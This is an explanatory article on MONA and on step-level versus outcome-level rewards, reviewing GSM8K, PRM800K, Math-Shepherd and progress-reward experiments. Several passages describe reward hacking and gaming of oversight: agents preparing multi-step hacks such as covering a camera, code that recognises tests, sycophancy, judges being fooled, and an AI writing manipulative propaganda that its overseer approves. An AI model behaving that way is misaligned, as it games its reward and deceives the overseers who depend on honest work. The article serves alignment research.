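Everything so far depends on what counts as one step, which the theorem doesn't define. Many tasks have natural units, such as a single turn in a conversation or a single request to a website. But a week-long step would also satisfy the theorem, and the agent could carry out an entire hack within it, as Uesato and colleagues had warned about large actions. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping a step safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. Such a step may be quite long for a weak agent and very short for a strongly superhuman one, though nobody knows how short.

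Lindner told Filan that he would look for the longest step in which the agent can neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people could not recover from. Longer steps give the agent more room to find good strategies, so excessive caution would limit what it can achieve. He imagines a research agent that works for an hour before an overseer judges whether its approach is sound. Ordinary training might let it work for a day and then judge the result. To choose a step length, developers would have to study what harm is possible on each timescale and test how well their overseers judge work of that length.

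Lindner also pointed out that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings is already a kind of MONA, because developers typically optimise one response at a time. The comparison also suggests a limit of MONA, since such chatbots can still learn sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, because it takes only one step.

A designer can also keep the step fixed and lengthen the period over which the agent gets credit. In *M*-step myopia, training sums the immediate rewards over a window of *M* steps, then adds the overseer's approval for the position at the end. With the longest window, this becomes ordinary RL. A discount factor gradually reduces the influence of later rewards, whereas *M*-step myopia leaves nearby rewards with most of their weight and drops those beyond the window.

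Rewards beyond the window can still influence a step indirectly. With a window of two steps, the first step gets no credit for the reward at step three, but the second step does. That reward therefore shapes what the agent learns to do at step two, which in turn affects how much the first step earns. Farquhar and colleagues find the effects of this hard to predict, but suspect they are more benign than those of optimising for the later reward directly.

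Nor does a longer window always bring better performance. The paper includes a small decision problem in which the agent chooses between two paths. These are the rewards as Lindner recalled them, and their totals match the paper's:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | +1 | −10 | +100 | +91 |
| Lower | −1 | +10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that considers one step takes the upper path and does very well by luck. One that considers two steps compares −9 with +9 and takes the lower path, with disastrous results. One that considers all three steps takes the upper path again. Similarly, an agent that considers only a few steps can carry out a long hack by luck if preparing for it happens to earn reward early.

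So there is no proof that myopic training excludes any particular class of hack. Farquhar and colleagues think finding a hack by accident is much less dangerous than training an agent to search for one. That is reasonable, but whether it holds depends on the environment. Lindner said the team had looked for assumptions that would give a strong guarantee and found none they were happy with.

### Why step-level feedback is not enough

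A commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post asked whether MONA just meant using process-based feedback instead of outcome-based feedback. Shah answered that it also meant "don't propagate rewards backwards in time", and that this was the paper's primary focus. The two are largely independent. The steering assistant, for example, was rated on each step but still came out ahead on the sum of those ratings. The main experiments gave MONA and ordinary RL identical feedback, so the two differed only in whether later rewards were credited to earlier steps.

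Rewarding each step while still passing credit back from the final outcome to earlier steps may even make matters worse. It favours behaviour that looks good at each step and scores well at the end. If cheating scores well, the agent has a reason to cheat in a way that looks proper, so the hack survives and becomes harder to find.

Part of the confusion comes from a change in what "process-based supervision" means. Lindner told Filan that some people had used the term to mean exactly what MONA does. People who discuss process supervision for reasoning models now typically mean rewarding individual steps but optimising the sum of those rewards. Evidence about process supervision in this later sense therefore doesn't directly test MONA. The 2022 maths comparison is closer to MONA than the later usage suggests, because its reinforcement learning optimised each step only for that step's own score.

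### Plans that training did not ask for

Richard Ngo questioned the value of this kind of training in his 2020 essay *Arguments against myopic training*. One of his concerns was that rewarding an agent one step at a time need not make it think only one step ahead. This is close to Byrnes's worry about goal misgeneralization. The theorem does not address this concern because it describes only what earns reward.

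Farquhar and colleagues call this worry reasonable. They describe an agent that reasons about its own goals and situation, then picks a single action that commits its future selves to pursuing those goals. Nothing in the training rewards this, but the sort of agent that does well in other respects might also think it a good idea. They don't believe this will necessarily happen, and they expect training methods like MONA to give developers finer control over how an agent relates to its future selves, but they offer no guarantee against it.

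Another of Ngo's arguments applies even if the agent's goals are exactly those that training rewards. An overseer who approves actions by imagining their consequences can misjudge the imagined outcome, just as they could misjudge the real one. In the version Filan put to Lindner, an AI is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph and imagines the rest. The finished book would be propaganda in favour of AI, but the overseer either doesn't realise this or is won over by it, expects the book to sell, and approves. Training has then rewarded the first step of a long manipulative plan, even though the reward covered only one step.

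Lindner granted that a policy like this could score as well as possible under MONA, but replied that training is unlikely to arrive at it, because training moves a model by small changes that each earn more reward. He thought Ngo's argument started from a model already planning against its overseers. Filan then invented a case without that starting point. An AI designs chemicals and happens to produce one that is slightly intoxicating. The overseer foresees that they will enjoy it and rate it well, so they rate it well now, and each slightly stronger version earns more. Lindner had no argument against the story as told. He thought the overseer was letting a future rating influence the present one, and that a person who saw the forecast while sober would be more suspicious than one who had already taken the drug. That added suspicion is an advantage over outcome-based feedback, but it depends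 on the overseer questioning why they would be pleased.

### Fooled judges

Another commenter on Farquhar and colleagues' post raised a more mundane concern about training a general computer-using agent on a vast number of small actions, with AI judges debating the merits of each. The commenter worried that the agent would just learn to produce actions that impress the judges and accomplish nothing.

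Shah doubted that a weak agent would manage this. He expected it to behave more like the restaurant agent, which sometimes clicks the wrong link. The overseer can see the history and is unlikely to approve the same mistake twice in a row, so the agent goes back and finds the booking page. Such an agent would be inefficient but not useless. He took no position on how it would compare with an agent trained on outcomes.

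For more capable agents, the answer has to be better oversight. Another commenter in the discussion proposed showing a human rater two possible next steps while AI debaters point out flaws, such as a step that only rephrases something from much earlier. The rater would mark down any leap they could not follow, even a correct one. The commenter conceded that an intelligent enough AI might still confuse the rater completely, but thought it was clearly easier to fool someone about the result of a weeks-long task than about one step of it. That comparison favours MONA, at least when the rater has the context to judge the step. A rater may lack that context, as with the aeroplane designer's question about bolts.

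MONA does not prevent hacks that take a single step. For example, a coding agent can write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues consider this easier to detect than a hack spread over several steps, and in their experiments a penalty for overly long programs discouraged it. They recommend MONA as one method among others and leave single-step hacks to scalable oversight.

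### Move 37 and superhuman performance

Byrnes's objection about AlphaGo's move 37 also applies to MONA, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that the move would be difficult or impossible to learn using MONA. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so a baffling move that wins is a good move. Where the reward may be flawed, people may be unable to tell whether a baffling strategy that scores well is brilliant or is exploiting a flaw.

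MONA's agents can still do better than their overseers. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for the case where the approval for an action equals the reward an expert would earn by taking over after it. Suppose an expert negotiator would open with a phone call and expect a reward of 60, but would expect 70 if taking over after a letter. An agent trained to imitate the expert would make the phone call, while an agent trained with MONA would learn to send the letter. The expert's choice is always among the options, so the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. The proof assumes perfect training and an accurate estimate of what the expert would earn.

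They also prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval equals the reward that an optimal agent would go on to earn. This matters less than it seems to, because "best" means best according to the reward the designers wrote down. If that reward has a flaw, this ideal approval would favour exploiting it. Approval based on the reward an expert would go on to earn is safer, because preparing a hack adds nothing to the approval if the expert would never carry it through.

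Estimates of how far such an agent could surpass its overseers rest on judgement for now. Lindner told Filan that he often recognises a research proposal as excellent even though he would not have thought of it himself. He therefore expects that his feedback could train an agent to do much better research than he does, and that feedback from better researchers could take it further. He does not claim that MONA would match outcome-based training with a well-specified reward. He hopes for an agent that is superhuman enough to provide many of the benefits, such as automating alignment research, without most of the risks. Collecting good approval would take a lot of resources, probably more than the simpler credit calculation would save.

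Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thought that move 37 was a poor example of what MONA would lose. AlphaGo's opponent, Lee Sedol, thought hard about the move when he returned to the board, and commentators found it unusual but soon began to see the point. Training on an amateur's approval would probably have discouraged the move, but training on a top professional's might not have. AI programs have also found opening moves that look wrong until someone plays out about ten further moves, and these are better examples of what a one-step judgement would miss. But ten moves is a small part of a game that typically lasts about 200, so an overseer who could look a little way ahead might still approve many of them.

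Filan proposed measuring the loss by training a Go program with MONA, using a strong amateur player's judgement as the approval, and seeing how far the program surpasses the amateur. Lindner liked the idea, and both thought a graduate student could probably do it.

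## DeepMind's 2022 experiment on school maths problems

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had already used school maths problems to make a comparison somewhat like the one Filan proposed for Go. They trained versions of one language model on different mixtures of step and outcome feedback, then measured each version's trace error and how often its answers were wrong. Step feedback improved the reasoning more than the answers, but a reward model trained only on outcomes gave much of the same benefit.

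### The problems and the model

The problems come from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them. Each comes with a solution that a person wrote in ordinary language, so the DeepMind team could train some models on whole solutions and others on answers alone without collecting the solutions themselves. They used 7,118 problems for training, 256 for checking progress during training and 1,319 for the final test. They used only one collection because finding and training people to judge solutions is expensive.

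Every version started from the same language model, which had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and could use a calculator. The model was not especially good at maths. The workshop version of *Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback* points out that the system with the previous record on GSM8K had a more suitable base model. Given only a few examples, that base model got 23.3% of the answers wrong, compared with 41.5% for DeepMind's.

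For each test problem, the model wrote 96 solutions and the team selected one. Without a reward model, they used majority voting, picking a random solution from those with the most common final answer. With a reward model, they added up the scores of the solutions reaching each answer, took the answer with the highest total, and picked its highest-scoring solution. Suppose three solutions reach 14, with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and two reach 12, with scores of 0.7 and 0.9. Majority voting would give 14, but using the reward model would give 12, because its scores total 1.6 compared with 0.6 for 14.

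### Two starting points and three kinds of reinforcement learning

Some versions started from few-shot prompting, in which the model sees five worked problems before the one it has to solve. Apart from those five, these versions learned from no human solutions or human judgements of steps. Other versions started from supervised finetuning, a process-based method that trains the model further to reproduce the human solutions in GSM8K. Finetuning was brief, at slightly more than two passes through the training problems.

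From either starting point, the team could add reinforcement learning, for which they used expert iteration. In each round, the model produces many attempts, a filter keeps the good ones, and the model trains on those. The three methods use different filters.

| Method | What the model writes | What the filter keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Final-answer RL | 96 whole solutions | Solutions with the right answer |
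| ORM-RL | 96 whole solutions | The solution with the highest ORM score |
| PRM-RL | 96 candidates for the next step | The step with the highest PRM score, after which the model continues from there |

PRM-RL treats each step as its own episode, so it is myopic, like MONA. But the PRM's score reflects only whether the steps so far are correct, whereas MONA's overseer judges how useful a step will be later. A true but pointless step would count as correct, so the reward does little to encourage progress towards an answer. The team capped each solution at 15 steps.

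### What the labels cost

Outcome labels take almost no effort to produce. To train an ORM, the team sampled 96 solutions to each training problem, roughly 680,000 in total, and used a program to check the answers. Final-answer RL needs only the known answer to each question, which is one to four tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), while finetuning needs a full written solution of hundreds of tokens.

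Step labels took much more work. The team tested 91 candidates on four solutions for which three of the researchers agreed on the first major mistake, and accepted the 21 people who got at least three right. They later discarded the work of four who often disagreed with the others. The team also tried having annotators write a corrected version of each bad step, but this failed because the task was hard to explain. For example, some people put the result of a calculation before the calculation, which is difficult for a model that writes from left to right.

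This left 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels. The team used their annotation budget on difficult problems, those where the finetuned model's majority answer was wrong. The dataset was too small to train a PRM from scratch, so they started with the trained ORM and adjusted it using the step labels.

To measure trace error, two people checked the reasoning in 200 correctly answered problems for each of ten versions of the model. The team left out wrong answers because those are easy to catch by other means, and for safety reasons they were more interested in the mistakes those checks miss.

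### The results

In the table below, each trace error is followed by a range in brackets. The low figure includes only solutions in which both raters found a mistake, and the high figure includes all those in which at least one did.

| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error (range) | Right answer and sound trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot only | Majority | 41.5% | not measured | – |
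| Few-shot + final-answer RL | Majority | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 61% |
| Finetuning + final-answer RL | Majority | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) | 70% |
| Finetuning | Majority | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 69% |
| Few-shot + final-answer RL | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 73% |
| Finetuning + final-answer RL | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 83% |
| Finetuning | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 81% |
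| Finetuning | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 83% |
| Few-shot + ORM-RL | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 81% |
| Finetuning + ORM-RL | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 84% |
| Finetuning + PRM-RL | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 84% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it, and Uesato and colleagues don't report it. For few-shot final-answer RL, 76.5% of answers were right and 80.2% of those had a sound trace, so about 61% of all problems had both.

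The main comparison is between few-shot final-answer RL, the most outcome-based method, and finetuning, the most process-based. With majority voting, their final-answer error rates were 23.5% and 22.3%, a difference of about 16 problems out of 1,319. Their trace error rates differed much more, at 19.8% and 11.4%. The model trained on answers alone reached the correct answer nearly as often, but more of its correct answers came with bad reasoning.

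The best versions, ORM-RL and PRM-RL, used reward models and performed almost identically. Their final-answer errors differed by about three problems, and their trace errors, 3.4% and 3.8%, differed by less than one solution in 200. Both did clearly better than earlier systems, whose best figures were 16.8% for final-answer error and 14.0% for trace error.

The finding of similar final-answer error is still cited, for example in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025), which cites the experiment as showing that outcome feedback gives comparable accuracy. But the similarity depends partly on choosing among 96 solutions. When the model instead wrote a single solution, taking the most likely token each time, final-answer RL from the few-shot start got 36.4% wrong and finetuning got 41.1% wrong. By that measure, outcome training did better by almost five points, with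 far cheaper labels.

The team also picked the best of five rounds of reinforcement learning by final-answer error on the test problems, which makes the results for every version that used reinforcement learning look slightly better than they should. This matters little when comparing ORM-RL with PRM-RL, since both had the same advantage, but finetuning alone did not have it.

### How much the raters disagreed

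The trace error for few-shot final-answer RL could be as low as 7.9% or as high as 31.7%, because one rater found a mistake and the other didn't in almost a quarter of the solutions. The range for finetuning is 4.8% to 18.0%, so the two ranges overlap considerably.

The overlap weakens the comparison less than it seems to, because a stricter or more lenient count moves both figures in the same direction. Counting only mistakes that both raters marked gives 7.9% for few-shot final-answer RL and 4.8% for finetuning, while counting those that either rater marked gives 31.7% and 18.0%. Finetuning is ahead by a similar ratio under both counts. The sample is also small, and by a rough calculation the gap between the averages is a little over two standard errors. Finetuning probably produced sounder reasoning than few-shot final-answer RL, but the experiment gives only a loose idea of how much sounder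 and can't distinguish between the best few versions.

The two raters agreed on whether a trace was sound 87% of the time. But most traces were sound, so the raters would have agreed about 80% of the time even if they had picked which traces to call sound at random, at the same rates. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.34. Kappa was 0.915 on the training solutions, where raters had to find the first mistake. Uesato and colleagues explain that a solution with a wrong answer often has one fairly obvious mistake, whereas a flaw in a solution with a right answer can be more subtle.

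The hand-picked mask solution came from few-shot final-answer RL. The team also published five trace errors from the same version that they had picked at random, and these are more mixed:

- In a problem about a leaking boat, the model confused litres per foot with litres per second, miscalculated the total as 1.6 litres, and then gave the correct answer of 16.
- In a problem about a bread seller, it added up the week's sales as 55 crates instead of 65. It then stated that he had sold 65 and was therefore 55 short of his target, which is right.
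- In a problem about a classroom of 30 boys, it claimed that there were three boys, repeated itself for several lines and still reached the right total.
- In a problem about cookies, the marked step gave the correct cost but had a strange string of decimals in the calculation.
- In a problem about counting sea creatures, the researchers themselves thought the solution was correct. An annotator had marked it wrong because of a blank line.

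So trace error includes nonsense, slips and formatting problems. The safety argument is about the first three cases, because their written reasoning doesn't support the answer. But five examples are too few to estimate how much of the measured error is like this.

### Did outcome training spoil the reasoning?

The experiment doesn't establish that rewarding answers made the reasoning worse, because the two versions in the main comparison had different starting points. One was finetuned on thousands of human solutions, while the other was prompted with only five. The finetuning might explain the gap in trace error, with final-answer reinforcement learning doing no harm. Measuring the few-shot model's trace error before any reinforcement learning would help to settle this, but the team didn't do so.

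A fairer test compares the finetuned model before and after adding final-answer RL. With majority voting, trace error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, a difference Uesato and colleagues note is not statistically significant. With an ORM selecting the solutions, it fell from 4.4% to 3.7%. Outcome training improved the answers slightly and had no measurable effect on the reasoning.

One of the paper's main claims, that all the models trained directly on final answers had high trace error (12.4% at best), holds only for models that started from the few-shot prompt. A model that was finetuned before final-answer RL had a trace error of 3.7% when an ORM selected its solutions, about as low as any version in the study. It would be more accurate to say that a model needs some source of good reasoning, either human solutions or a reward model, and needs both to reach the lowest trace errors.

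If outcome training leaves existing good reasoning intact, that is still a significant result for safety, because developers could teach good reasoning first and reward correct answers afterwards. However, the reinforcement learning in this experiment was mild, with five rounds of training the model to imitate a filtered set of its own solutions. Much heavier outcome training might have a larger effect.

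### The outcome-trained reward model that checked steps

The most unexpected result was that the ORM, though trained only on outcome labels, agreed more often with the human step labels. On 913 steps from 162 solutions that it had not trained on, its judgements matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels 77% of the time.

A solution might have three sound lines and then a mistake that leads to a wrong answer. An ORM that marks only those three lines as correct agrees with every step label but disagrees with the outcome labels on those three lines.

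Some of this is to be expected. After a good first line, nobody can know whether the model will make a mistake later, so a sensible estimate of success may well be high. The last line is a better test, because the solution is finished and the two kinds of label can differ only if the answer is right but the reasoning is wrong. The ORM's predictions again agreed more with the step labels, so in most of these cases it rejected a solution with a right answer, even though it had been trained to accept such solutions. This test depends on how many of the 162 solutions had a right answer and bad reasoning, which was probably not many.

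Uesato and colleagues suspect that checking whether each step follows was easier for the ORM to learn than judging the final answer directly. The ORM doesn't have the answer key, so judging the answer directly would require solving the problem internally. When an ORM chose among the finetuned model's solutions, trace error fell from 11.4% to 4.4%, which supports their explanation. Trace error counts only problems with right answers, so a reward model that checked only the answer would not be expected to lower it.

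Cobbe and colleagues, who invented this kind of reward model for GSM8K, had seen hints of the same thing. Their model did better when it was trained to predict success after every token instead of only at the end, and they suspected that this encouraged it to judge the reasoning throughout. But a much smaller reward model could still be useful, which suggested that it relied on fairly crude cues. Performance also started to fall when the reward model had more than about 400 solutions per problem to choose from, which they attributed to solutions that fooled it. So a reward model that has learned to check steps can still be exploited by enough searching.

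The team also used the ORM as a reward. Few-shot ORM-RL had a trace error of 5.5%, against 12.4% for few-shot final-answer RL with the same kind of selection, and it also got fewer answers wrong. It did better even though the ORM only imperfectly estimates whether an answer is right, while final-answer RL uses the true answer. The likely explanation is that the ORM rejects many solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which final-answer RL accepts. ORM-RL used five worked solutions and no human step labels, so most of the improvement in reasoning did not require people to supervise steps.

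### Whether the ORM result would hold elsewhere

The team warned that the result might be specific to maths, for two reasons. One is that judging a solution to a word problem by its steps is much easier for a model than working out the answer unaided. The other is that wrong steps in maths rarely lead to right answers, so labels based on answers carry a lot of information about reasoning, which an ORM can learn. In other areas, bad behaviour such as manipulating users may help to produce a good result, and a reward model trained on results would then learn to favour it.

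In *GLoRe*, Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) examined the question more closely using other models and found that an ORM is a better substitute for a PRM when the model being judged is larger and the task is easier. They attribute this to the fact that an ORM predicts whether a particular model will succeed from a given point. If that model almost always fails at division, the ORM will give a division problem a low score before the model has written a line. They found that ORMs therefore scored intermediate steps too low and often flagged valid ones as mistakes. The 85% agreement was measured with one large model on fairly easy problems, so it may not hold for smaller models or harder problems.

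Harder maths also weakens the link between right answers and right reasoning. *ProcessBench* (2024) includes human judgements of model solutions to problems from OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, two collections of very difficult competition problems. Of the solutions with correct answers, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH contained a wrong step. Outcome labels would mark every step of these flawed solutions as correct. An ORM might still learn to reject some of them, as it did on GSM8K, but its labels would be much more misleading.

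### What the human step labels added

The near tie between ORM-RL and PRM-RL is weaker evidence about step labels than it seems. The PRM began as a copy of an ORM, so the experiment compares an outcome-trained reward model with one that was also trained on some step labels. ORM-RL also filters whole solutions, while PRM-RL filters one step at a time, so a worse filtering method could have cancelled out the benefit of better labels.

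A cleaner comparison uses the finetuned model alone and changes only the reward model that selects its solutions. The PRM gave a final-answer error of 14.1% and a trace error of 3.5%, while the ORM gave 14.8% and 4.4%. The PRM's lead amounts to only about nine test problems and two rated solutions. Either step labels add little in school maths, or 1,560 labelled solutions were too few to show their benefit. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues favour the second explanation. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), they found a clear advantage for step labels on harder problems.

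Working one step at a time may itself have been a handicap. In early experiments, the team used reward models at test time to choose the best of 96 candidates for each step, instead of the best of 96 whole solutions. Final-answer error rose by about one point with the PRM and three with the ORM. Uesato looked at the failures and found that often a valid next step existed but none of the 96 candidates contained it, and often all 96 made the same mistake. Whole solutions vary more, because small differences in early lines lead to different later ones.

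PRM-RL generates its training data in this stepwise way. When the trained models wrote only one solution per problem, PRM-RL got 34.4% wrong and ORM-RL got 31.2% wrong, a difference of about 42 test problems. The gap nearly disappears when a reward model chooses among 96 solutions. The lack of variety may be the cause, though the team didn't test this. If so, the extra errors come from how the model searches for good steps and aren't inherent in rewarding steps separately. Uesato and colleagues suggested showing the model the steps that the reward model had already rejected, so that it would try different ones.

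### Declining to answer

The team also used the reward model to choose which questions to leave unanswered. When the finetuned model declined the 30% of questions on which its selected solution had the lowest PRM score, the error rate on the remaining questions fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. Declining half the questions lowered it to 1.5%.

The model would have got about 186 of the 1,319 test problems wrong if it had answered them all. Declining nearly 400 left only about 25 wrong answers, so it avoided roughly 160 wrong answers but gave up roughly 235 right ones. This works well for a maths tutor that can refer a pupil to a teacher, but poorly where every question needs an answer.

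Abstaining cut the finetuned model's error by a factor of about five with either an ORM or a PRM, but it cut the error of few-shot final-answer RL by a factor of only three. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model can estimate its confidence from the steps more reliably when a model's reasoning is usually sound, though they say this needs more investigation. If they are right, sound reasoning is useful even to someone who only cares about the answers, because it makes wrong answers easier to spot.

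### The limits of a maths test

The team tested whether either kind of feedback gave skills that carried over better to other maths problems. They used 633 introductory algebra questions from MATH, a harder collection, and gave the models no further training. Every version got between 63% and 68% of the questions wrong, and the differences showed no pattern by type of feedback.

GSM8K has since become too easy to separate leading models. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) put the accuracy of frontier models at about 95%. They also found errors in about 5% of the questions, whereas Cobbe and colleagues had estimated under 2%. One flawed question has ten stalls of cows in its first sentence and twenty in its second. Flawed questions probably caused some of the 12.7% error of DeepMind's best version, but they are unlikely to have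 favoured either kind of feedback, since every version was tested on the same questions.

More important for the safety case, the models had no opportunity to tamper with anything. They couldn't reach the answer key or influence the annotators, and a strange line in one solution didn't affect how anyone marked the next. The worst they did was get the arithmetic wrong. The experiment therefore supports the claims that step feedback can match outcome feedback in performance and can improve reasoning, at least on short problems, but it didn't test the claim about tampering.

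The experiment also didn't test whether people can judge steps that are beyond their understanding. The annotators could see GSM8K's own solution while they marked the model's, and the maths was well within their understanding. Judging the steps of Byrnes's aeroplane designer would be much harder.

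## Later experiments on step-level rewards in mathematics

The DeepMind team's 9,856 step labels had improved the choice of answers only slightly. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder problems with about 80 times as many labels, and this time step labels clearly worked better. Researchers then looked for ways to get step labels without paying people. A common method is to calculate them from final answers. Such labels can speed up learning, but the safety argument doesn't apply to them.

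### OpenAI's larger comparison

The problems came from MATH, which had supplied the DeepMind team's extra algebra questions. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions, and human annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral until they reached the first negative one. The annotators knew the correct answer but, unlike DeepMind's, had no worked solution to compare against. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

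To make each label more informative, the team mostly showed people wrong solutions that the current PRM rated highly, since the PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each. In a separate test with smaller models, this was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions.

An early stage of the project showed a weakness of rewarding steps for correctness alone. People marked several candidates for the next step, and the solution continued from one they had accepted. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress, so the team switched to marking complete solutions.

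For the main test, the model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems that the team had kept out of training. The PRM scored each solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct, so three steps at 0.9 each would score about 0.73. Its top-ranked solution had the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting, and the PRM's lead over both grew with the number of solutions. The team also ran the comparison on recent exams that the models could not have seen in training, with 100 solutions per problem.

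| Exam | Problems | Majority vote | ORM | PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

These comparisons are not quite fair, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the large PRM replaced the human labellers and small reward models were trained on identical solutions. One kind of small model was trained on step labels, another on a single verdict per solution from the large PRM, and a third on only a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. The single verdict worked better than the answer check because the large PRM gives low scores to solutions that reach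 the right answer by luck. So lucky solutions explain part of the ORM's weakness, and the rest seems to come from the lack of information about where a solution went wrong.

Problem difficulty and the number of labels also help explain why the 2022 result was different. Most solutions to hard problems contain a mistake, so a reward model learns little from one more solution marked wrong. In the small-scale experiment, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, which matches the near tie in 2022, and step labels pulled ahead only as their number grew. GPT-4's greater ability is probably not the main reason for the difference, since the small models also benefited.

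An alignment tax is the performance lost by using a safer method. Lightman and colleagues claimed that process supervision has a negative tax, meaning that it is safer and also performs better. OpenAI's announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), qualified this claim with "at least in the math domain".

The announcement describes a model trained by rewarding each correct step, but the team used the step labels only to train the reward model. The model that wrote the solutions was not trained with reinforcement learning. The team also graded the chosen solutions by their final answers and did not measure trace error. They showed that step labels produce a better reward model for choosing among finished solutions, but they did not test what happens when a model is trained against that reward model.

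### Step labels without people

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with a calculation. It defines a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer.

1. Take a solution and cut it off after the step in question.
2. Have a language model, the "completer", finish the solution eight times.
3. Compare the eight final answers with the known one.
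4. Label the step good if at least one answer is right.

A softer version uses the fraction of answers that are right, so three right answers out of eight would give 0.375 instead of 1. The team used the all-or-nothing version because it was easier to fit into ordinary language-model training. They labelled about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems this way.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model got 44.5% of the MATH test problems right when the resulting PRM chose among 256 solutions, compared with 40.4% when an ORM chose and 39.4% with majority voting. On GSM8K, the PRM led the ORM by only 93.2% to 91.8%, so the advantage was again larger on harder problems. The team also used the PRM for reinforcement learning, which Lightman's team had not tried. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's score on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with a reward after each step, and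 to 31.3% with an ORM's reward at the end.

In *Rewarding Progress* (2024), Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues at Google and Carnegie Mellon University argued that automatic step labels measured the wrong thing, noting that they had so far improved on ORMs by only 1–2%. The labels estimate the chance of reaching a correct answer after a given step, which depends on the earlier steps as well as that one. Suppose one partial solution has a 60% chance of ending correctly, and its next step lowers that to 55%. Another has a 20% chance, and its next step raises it to 40%. A search that keeps the solution with the higher chance would choose the first, even though its latest step made a correct answer less likely.

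They proposed rewarding progress, the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it. This is −0.05 for the first step and +0.20 for the second. (Reinforcement learning researchers call this quantity the advantage.)

Measuring a step's progress with the model's own continuations adds nothing to training, because standard algorithms already compute it from the outcome reward. So Setlur's team had a different model, the prover, write the continuations. The prover should be neither too weak nor too strong, because if it always fails or always succeeds, its success rate is the same after good and bad steps.

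One way to make a prover is to give the original model several attempts and count the best. If a step raises the chance of success in one attempt from 0.2 to 0.4, it raises the chance of at least one success in four attempts from 0.59 to 0.87, which makes the step's value easier to see. With 32 attempts, the chance is above 0.999 either way and the difference almost disappears. In the experiments, four attempts worked better than two or 32. A weaker prover can also help a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for the 9-billion-parameter model.

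The team tested the method on MATH with Google's Gemma 2 models. Searching step by step with a verifier trained to predict progress was over 8% more accurate than picking whole solutions with an ORM. In reinforcement learning, adding progress to the outcome reward raised accuracy by over 7% compared with the ORM's reward alone, and training needed about a sixth as many samples to reach the same accuracy.

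### Why these labels lack the safety property

Both methods score a step by how the solution might turn out. In the 2022 mask problem, a person marks "2 days in a day" wrong. Math-Shepherd would mark the same step good, because the completer, already given six times two, would almost certainly finish with 12. Wang and colleagues accept that their definition adds some noise to the labels. Setlur and colleagues reject step correctness as the aim, since a model may need to write repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach the answer.

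Labelling a step by the rewards of continuations from it does little harm in maths, but elsewhere it would reward preparations for a hack. If an agent can cheat once it has covered a camera, continuations from that point earn more reward, so covering the camera gets a high label. MONA's rules forbid approval calculated from outcomes for this reason.

Progress labels do little to change what training ultimately favours. Suppose a solution starts with a 0.4 chance of success, which rises to 0.6, falls to 0.5 and reaches 1 when the right answer appears. Each step is scored by how much it changes that chance, so the scores are +0.2, −0.1 and +0.5. They add up to 0.6, the final result minus the starting chance. Every solution that starts at 0.4 and reaches the right answer therefore gets the same total, whether or not its reasoning is sound.

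Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove more generally that the best policy under progress rewards is also the best under the original outcome reward, whichever prover measures the progress. This is desirable if the outcome reward is right, but if it has a flaw, the policy that best exploits the flaw still scores highest. Crediting each step only with its own progress, as Setlur's team do for the progress part of their reward, would not restore the safety property either, because the progress score is itself a forecast of the outcome.

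Rewarding the chance of success can even lead to worse performance than rewarding the change in it. Jia's team construct a task in which the policy that maximises those chances falls short of the best policy by at least a third of the greatest possible reward. In the earlier Gemma experiments, when Setlur and colleagues rewarded a strong prover's chance of success, the trained models only reworded the question and never solved it. A strong prover can succeed just as well from a reworded question as from the original, so every rewording earned a high score.

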